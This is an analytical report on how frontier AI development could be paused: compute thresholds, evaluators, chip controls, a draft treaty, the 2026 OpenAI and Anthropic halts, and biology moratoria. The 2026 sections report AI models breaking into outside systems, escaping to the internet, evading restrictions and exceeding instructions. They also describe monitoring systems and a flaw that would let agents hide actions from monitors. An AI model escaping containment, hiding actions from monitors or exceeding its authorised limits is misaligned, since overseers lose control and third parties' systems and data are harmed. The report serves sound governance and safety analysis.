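perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A stronger model that gives every word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a threshold would apply to models whose perplexity fell below a certain number.

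Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. One likely reason is that companies differ in how they divide text into the fragments, or tokens, that their models read. If another model divided the same passage into eight tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, or 2. It would look much stronger while predicting the passage no better. Companies could correct for this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token, but they would also have to agree on a passage that none of their models had seen in training.

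Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model given more time to reason can solve harder problems without getting better at predicting text. A company could therefore add dangerous abilities without approaching a threshold based on perplexity alone, so the other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to detect many of them.

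OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. But outsiders cannot verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's proposal also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Because the proposal relies on agreement among the companies, it also faces the antitrust problem. Amodei would instead give the decisions to public authorities.

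### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether a company's staff are using a new model to design the next one, so someone has to check inside the company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do this. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. During a waiting period, for example, they could examine records of how staff had used the new model.

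The precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors represent a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR has no such powers and can see only what Anthropic agrees to show it. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to accept evaluators under a system similar to bank supervision.

So far, the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, but thezvi writes that neither gives them full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. He is an outside commentator, but Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's October study are consistent with his account.

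Partial access may be enough for evaluators to check a simple halt, but not a waiting period with exemptions for safety research. They can confirm that a large training run has stopped by looking at how the company uses its chips, without learning the methods behind the run. To confirm that a research project is really about safety, they have to understand the project, which may involve learning the company's most valuable secrets.

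Evaluators also need someone who can act on what they find. thezvi doubts that audits and risk reports will do much to constrain a company that follows the rules only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and maintains its own separate policy.

### Using chips to enforce a pause

A government could also enforce a pause through AI companies' chips, and the simplest version needs no new hardware. The first of four options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running existing models. Customers would keep their service, and no computing power would be left to train new models.

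Inspectors would need to tell inference from training, and the tools for this are not ready. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model spends much of the training attempting problems, which can look like ordinary use. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments fund research on the tools or require chipmakers to build them into chips. Inspectors or tamper-proof cameras could check that nobody had physically altered the chips.

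In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed to avoid the problem by changing the chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained their "hardwired pause" to Nautilus. The United States and China would each agree to pause if it could verify the other's compliance. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training requires. Governments would register the existing chips and check that nobody used them for training until the new chips had replaced them. The pause would last about ten years.

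Inference-only chips could also refuse to run any model that had not passed safety tests. In one form, the manufacturer builds a particular model's design and learned settings permanently into the chip. Three of the researchers wrote in Mint that such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models replace old ones quickly. A pause would remove this disadvantage.

The plan relies on a supply chain with very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, gives figures for other stages:

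| Stage | Concentration |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators (the chips that train and run models) | One firm supplies about 86% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | 92% takes place in Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market |

Because there are so few suppliers, governments could track new chips from the factory to the buyer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that chip tracking could keep new chips under control, and that governments could feasibly halt production in the worst case. Secret factories cannot yet make frontier AI chips, although thieves might steal some chips during transport.

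These chokepoints may not last. Fithian says China is not close to having a complete supply chain of its own, but is probably closer than any other country because Western restrictions shut it out of parts of the existing one. *The Closing Window* recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated. Such controls preserve the means of enforcing a pause, but they also give China a reason to become self-sufficient and perhaps to distrust the countries proposing the pause.

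Large-scale cheating would be difficult. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A government secretly training a stronger model would have to explain what a similar number of chips were doing all that time.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection, so the claim that the pause could last ten years is doubtful. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only about two after ten years. The researchers accept that the pause's length depends on how fast efficiency improves and that cheating would become easier to hide. A ten-year pause would need either limits on research or an unexpected slowdown in algorithmic progress.

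The researchers also mention that governments might fail to find enough of the existing chips or lose patience with the agreement, and that companies that already had frontier models could become protected monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. They hope that states would comply because a state that broke the agreement for a quick gain would lose the benefits of future cooperation. That reasoning works for ordinary trade disputes but is much weaker if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

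The design does have an advantage at the restart. Once the old chips were out of service, no large stock of training chips would be left for developers to use when the pause ended. Factories would have to make more, which would give governments some time to set limits and watch how developers used the new chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that stop working unless their owner has a current licence. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The chip then checks the signature against a matching public key in its circuits. Because the number changes each time, an owner cannot reuse an old licence. Even after about 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The authority could begin a pause by refusing to issue licences. It would also hold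 great power over everyone who used the chips, so governments would have to agree beforehand who kept the key.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. The pause would begin when the agreement took effect, not in response to an accident or test result.

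The draft limits each training run by the number of computing operations it uses:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The superintelligence bill now before Congress starts at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's upper limit. Some models already released by 2025 exceed the treaty's limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model requires, and they think setting them too high is far worse than setting them too low.

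Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need about four years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit, so an owner could hardly break the limit with so few chips. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than two months.

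For this reason the draft also restricts research. A single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to prohibit. Governments would check on these researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could misuse some of the monitoring.

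Governments would combine sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but monitoring devices built into them could later reduce the number of visits. If a country broke the rules openly, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its work.

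*AI breakout time* borrows a test for such agreements from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach the forbidden goal after deciding to break the agreement. It has to be longer than the time others need to notice and respond. Fithian estimates that a country that kept 100,000 training chips could train another Astra in four to six months, so other governments would have to detect and stop it within that time. If countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI. Calculating breakout time cannot prevent an agreement from collapsing under political pressure, as the Iran deal later did.

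The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are much more demanding than a fixed end date, but deciding whether they have been met would still require judgement, and the draft leaves the details open.

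Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to it in stages, as countries have often done in arms control. The early stages would be useful even if countries never completed the later ones, since a register of chips or a shared method of inspection could support a shorter pause.

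### What an emergency could not improvise

A company can stop its own training quickly because it controls its own computers. Joint action takes longer, and measures that need new hardware take longest. Formal models of a pause can leave out these delays. *Agreements Have a Clock*, for example, assumes that a pause takes effect immediately.

Delay also makes a pause harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues argue that chips will spread to more places, that governments may build secret facilities, and that a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone acts. The timings below are rough estimates based on what each measure requires, and strong political support could speed up some of the measures.

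| Measure | Likely time to prepare | What an emergency could not improvise |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops its own training or releases | Days to weeks | Very little, although a restart condition written in a hurry may be poor |
| One company makes its newest model wait before it helps with research | Weeks | A definition of safety work that outsiders accept |
| A government makes companies spend their computing power on inference | Weeks with existing legal powers, otherwise months or years | The legal powers and a reliable way to detect training |
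| Rival companies warn one another and pause together | Months | Antitrust clearance and an auditor they all trust |
| Embedded evaluators check a company's conduct | Weeks to agree, months to become effective | Familiarity with the company's systems |
| A regulator enforces common capability thresholds | A year or more | Tests that give comparable results at every company |
| Governments register existing AI chips | A year or more | Complete records of past sales |
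| Inspectors verify how owners use their chips | Years | Monitoring equipment that owners cannot deceive |
| Inference-only chips or chips with off-switches replace existing ones | Years | New designs and enough factory output |
| The United States and China enforce a treaty | Years | Inspection rights and agreed responses to cheating |

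## What the AI pauses of 2026 show

AI companies stopped or delayed frontier work several times in 2026, before most of these tools existed. US export controls forced one of the halts, and the companies chose the others. The table lists the main cases.

| Halt | What set it off | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Anthropic's judgement that the model was too dangerous for the public | General release | February to June |
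| Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | US export controls | Customers' access | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses RL | The attack on Hugging Face | RL on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run | The attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | That run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training | Apparently, break-ins by its own models during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL | Several weeks |
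| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | A research model's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | The release planned for October | Indefinite |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | No incident, according to Anthropic | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks |

Three of these halts affected only releases or customers. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. But a company that holds back a model can still use it for research. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during tests.

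The halts to training and testing are better evidence about how to pause development. Anthropic announced one on August 31, after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Four models were involved, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, and one gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. The company later blamed a testing partner for leaving internet access on, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

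### OpenAI's halts in July and August

OpenAI had paused internal access to one model before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On July 20, the company described the new model, which could work on a task for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI restored access after replaying the past failures against new safeguards. That is an unusually clear test for restarting, although it covers only faults that OpenAI had already seen.

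OpenAI's models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If one supposedly isolated environment had failed, others could too.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, and staff then reviewed projects one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

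By then OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On August 6, it concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released and that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

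This part of the slowdown was close to a planned pause. A measured capability triggered it under an existing rule, and OpenAI acted within a day. The rule was less helpful in deciding when to restart. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and during the pause it set stricter requirements for security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the large RL run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

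OpenAI used much of the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. Before the attack, it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each token, and passes anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

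This is a small prepared emergency stop, because it gives staff instructions before the next incident. The halt also interrupted some safety research, since many Astra projects could not resume until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first, which reduced the interruption but did not eliminate it.

### How the September pause ended

On September 20, soon after the new safeguards were in place, an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), a Spanish-language report, says OpenAI's monitoring system detected this in less than 15 minutes and a person began to review it soon afterwards. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours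 later. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

Detection had improved since July, when Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. But the automatic stop had failed, and a faster or more capable model could have done serious damage in two and a half hours. Companies need to rehearse such stops, as they test the models, because a written procedure doesn't help much if the system that carries it out fails.

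OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The escape may not have been the only reason. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian report, notes that the public had recently learned of OpenAI agents exceeding their instructions while collecting data from US government websites. The agents had found software developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

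The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The teams found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let the agents escape from restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to the company, the agents had found no easy way to get online without being detected by its monitoring system.

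That is a more demanding test than waiting for a fixed period. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided the result was good enough. A route that is hard to exploit today may also be easy for a stronger model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and lets them practise browsing on stored web pages. It plans to keep this restriction until its safeguards justify wider access, but Diario TI points out that OpenAI has not specified what improvements that would take.

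Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks late. OpenAI announced it on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

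### Anthropic's delay and what outsiders can confirm

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best available example of a company slowing development without an emergency. Amodei announced it on November 30, but Anthropic had already mentioned it in the October prospectus for its share sale.

Anthropic's explanations for the delay differ slightly. In the prospectus, the company said it wanted to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model works, from theft. In November, Amodei also gave improving alignment as a reason. Both can be true, and the company may have added alignment work after deciding on the delay, but the change makes it harder to know what the delay was originally meant to achieve.

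Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic described the delay as a business risk before listing its shares and as safety leadership afterwards. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, but the prospectus strengthens the claim that a delay occurred, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes that Anthropic moved something.

The length of the delay is harder to confirm. Outsiders never saw the original start date and may not see the new one. A move from November to January, with a six-week minimum, could mean a delay of six weeks to about three months. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model would have been ready for pretraining in November. If its data or chips were going to be late, Anthropic would have had to wait for part of that time even without the pause.

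Anthropic decided on the delay after a summer of incidents, even if no specific incident caused it. Its own models had broken into outside systems, and OpenAI had twice stopped work after similar failures. These events may have made a precaution easier to justify to staff and investors. The delay is therefore weak evidence that companies would slow down in a year without accidents.

More is publicly known about how Anthropic is using the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. Staff are improving the training data and RL tasks, and they check whether important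 new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

Some of this work did not require a delay. According to Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, the first staff transfers took place over the preceding few months. The delay matters most for protecting the new model's weights. Anthropic cannot recover them once someone has copied them, so it makes sense to build the secure cluster before they exist.

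Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and restricted internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. These measures are in some ways more informative than the pretraining delay because they apply to models it can already test. Anthropic has not published a comparable standard for starting the next pretraining run, so it is hard to judge Amodei's promise to extend the delay if necessary.

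Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to recognise that situation and then stop. Without a test for when to stop, a company under commercial pressure can keep finding reasons to believe that it is safe to continue.

### Whether the delay was better made than the forced halts

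The table compares the main halts at the two companies on the questions that matter for planning. In all three cases, the company alone decided when to stop and restart.

| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule written beforehand | Partly. The Preparedness Framework required a slowdown for Astra. | Partly. The August procedure covered the single run, but not a wider pause. | None published |
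| Main use of the time | Isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Attacks on its own defences, and repairs | Protection against theft, and alignment |
| Restart condition | New security and safety requirements in place | Repairs to the flaws that agents found | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Outside check | Outside experts studied the attack | METR and Redwood reported flaws but did not verify the fixes | None published |

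Anthropic's delay was better timed than OpenAI's. Anthropic acted before the training run began, so it did not have to interrupt work and could decide in advance which staff to move. OpenAI had to stop projects already running and then find out which were safe to resume. Anthropic also improved its security before it had a new model to protect.

Restart conditions were better for OpenAI's forced halts. The incidents revealed particular faults, so staff could repair them and check whether agents could still get out. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the incidents it also worked with the security company CrowdStrike to confirm what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI did not say that any of these organisations had to approve the restart.

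A company that pauses without an incident has no obvious fault to test for, so it has to choose a test. Anthropic could, for example, have hired outside experts to try to steal a dummy set of weights, and promised not to begin pretraining until the experts had failed for a fixed number of weeks. Acting early gave Anthropic time to write and publish a condition like this and to prepare a better pause than OpenAI's, but on the public evidence it only partly used that opportunity.

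The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, while OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at once. The companies also disclosed different things. Anthropic may have a detailed internal test for restarting, and OpenAI's conditions may have been less orderly than they appear in its announcements.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not given a figure. Even the direct costs are uncertain. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

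Idle chips could cost more. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million. The real loss was probably smaller because OpenAI could use many of its chips for other work. Some costs continue after a pause. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

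Losing ground to rivals could be more expensive than either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the escape that led to OpenAI's pause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI after Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By then Anthropic had decided to delay its next model.

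These releases show that rivals kept going, but not that they gained from the pauses, because they had probably done most of the work on the models before the pauses began. OpenAI also released Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its large RL run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it may not have delayed the version that customers received.

There is no clear sign that OpenAI lost customers in the short term. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when OpenAI's halts began. This does not disprove OpenAI's claim, because a pause in training affects the models a company will sell months later. The cost might not be visible until 2027, and even then it would be hard to separate from the effects of price cuts, rival products and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

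A delay could be expensive for Anthropic because its customers quickly move to newer models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors without similar constraints. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

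Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. But the rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

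A longer delay by one company would be harder to sustain. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not pace frontier development alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Both companies have accepted short interruptions under these conditions, but a delay of six months or a year would be a much greater sacrifice.

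### Whether the pauses reduced the danger

Neither company has published a measurement of how much safer its pauses made its models. The most direct evidence is discouraging, because another model escaped 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large RL run on August 28 under stricter requirements. Those requirements had left at least one route to the internet open, though the escape was much smaller than the July attack and OpenAI noticed it quickly.

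Stronger security may also help only briefly. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". She expects agents to be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives as those in the July attack, to try to find holes in the new defences. On this view, a pause helps most if researchers use it to change what models try to do. OpenAI expanded its alignment training in August, but it has not shown that its models now make fewer attempts to escape.

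A few quiet weeks after a restart would not settle the matter either. Suppose serious escapes happen at random about once every 60 days, roughly the time between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the escape in September. The chance of none in the 22 days between the restart on October 1 and its announcement would be:

e^(−22/60) ≈ 0.69

OpenAI would therefore have had about a 69% chance of a quiet period even if the pause had achieved nothing. Outside evaluators could learn more by comparing how often models tried to get around their restrictions per 1,000 tasks before and after a pause. They would have to use similar tasks each time and include some that the models could not recognise as tests.

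The wider evidence is also limited. All the halts took place at two companies, which supplied most of the information about them and had reasons to appear responsible and in control. The known halts to training lasted days or weeks, which is too short to show whether a large capability overhang would build up, whether researchers would move to countries without a pause, or whether political support would last.

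## Research moratoria in biology

The AI halts of 2026 were too short to show how a long pause ends, but biologists have more experience. A pause on some genetic engineering began in 1974, lasted seven months and gave way to rules that scientists accepted. A pause on bird flu experiments in 2012 was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and the United States has twice suspended funding for work that could make pathogens more dangerous. Biologists are now trying to stop anyone from creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. In each case someone had to settle what the pause would cover, what would trigger it, who would decide, how compliance would be verified and when work could restart. Some handled these questions much better than others.

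### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already given up a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, for the same type of experiment.

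Berg led a committee of 11 scientists whose letter appeared in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- Making plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

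They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. That condition for restarting is vague, but the meeting gave people a date by which they would have to apply it.

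The letter described the risk as potential rather than demonstrated, and no accident had prompted it. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could hardly have published the result without admitting the breach.

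About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that participants agreed to resume most of the work if containment matched the estimated risk. The lowest of four containment levels required only ordinary precautions such as laboratory coats, while the highest required air locks, showers and treatment of the waste air. Some experiments were still ruled out, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

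The participants also recognised that biologists could build bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. They thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss then developed such a strain of *E. coli*. The pause gave researchers a reason to invent this safety technique, which made it easier to restart the experiments.

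NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. It began to relax them in 1978, as experience and experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Berg and colleagues had planned for this. They wanted stricter protection at the beginning and called their risk ratings "interim assignments", which later experience might move up or down. The much-revised guidelines are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

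Critics had two main complaints about Asilomar. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so the meeting dealt almost entirely with laboratory safety. The participants were also few and mostly from the field. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls them "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

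The public became involved in July 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months. The council later extended the halt. After a panel of residents studied the question, the city let the work go ahead in early 1977 under somewhat stricter rules than NIH's. Kennedy's criticism was justified, since people who had no say in the first decision reopened it. The narrow agenda is easier to defend, because participants could agree on containment in four days and would probably not have agreed on biological weapons in that time.

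In hindsight, the moratorium may have been unnecessary. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to see it as a mistake. But it delayed a limited set of experiments only briefly, and biologists were willing to pause voluntarily again in 2012. This is evidence against the fear that one unnecessary pause makes the next impossible, at least when the first is brief and limited.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

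H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people and spreads poorly between them, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. A US government advisory board feared that others could copy the work and asked the journals to publish the papers without the details.

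On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets, but would continue to study viruses that emerged in nature. No virus had escaped, so this was an improvised pause rather than a crisis halt. The researchers stopped because of two finished experiments and the public alarm about them.

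The scope was clear enough that scientists knew what they could do. The 60-day limit was less useful because the researchers had not specified what anyone had to decide by the end of it. Three separate questions took different lengths of time to answer.

| Question | Outcome | Time from the start of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to publish the two papers | The advisory board reversed its position in March, and both papers appeared in full | Five months |
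| How to review research that others could misuse | The US government issued a general policy in March 2012 | Just over two months |
| Under what conditions to resume | Researchers lifted the pause in January 2013 where governments had set safety conditions; the United States set its own in February | About 13 months for the United States |

The pause lasted about six times as long as planned, and it ended at different times in different countries. Scientists in the United States, and those abroad whose work relied on American funding, had to wait for the US government to decide, while laboratories elsewhere with other funding could restart sooner. Laboratories waiting on the slowest government therefore restarted last, regardless of how good their safeguards were.

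The researchers who lifted the pause still believed that the experiments were worth the risk, and many of their critics still disagreed. The American conditions of February 2013 required officials to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal, so the argument continued in a review process.

Amodei's proposed wait between AI models would by default end on schedule, even if nobody had answered a safety question. The flu researchers instead kept their pause in place until governments acted, but they had no way to make governments act on time.

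### Gain-of-function research since 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, but the controversy is about experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In the summer of 2014, three failures at US federal laboratories became public. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to a poultry research centre. Workers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found vials of smallpox virus that someone had left in a storage room decades earlier. Nobody fell ill, and none of the incidents involved gain-of-function research.

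The White House nevertheless responded on October 17 by pausing new funding for certain gain-of-function studies. The accidents prompted the government to act at that time, but its choice of which research to stop came from the older dispute about bird flu. The pause could not have prevented someone from mislabelling a sample or forgetting a box of smallpox. It was still a reasonable precaution, since a laboratory that makes such mistakes could also release an enhanced virus.

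The pause covered work that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route, so its scope depended heavily on judgment. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a vaccine in mice may first adapt the virus to infect them. That work could fall under the pause because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, even though it is meant to protect people and may not make the virus more dangerous to them.

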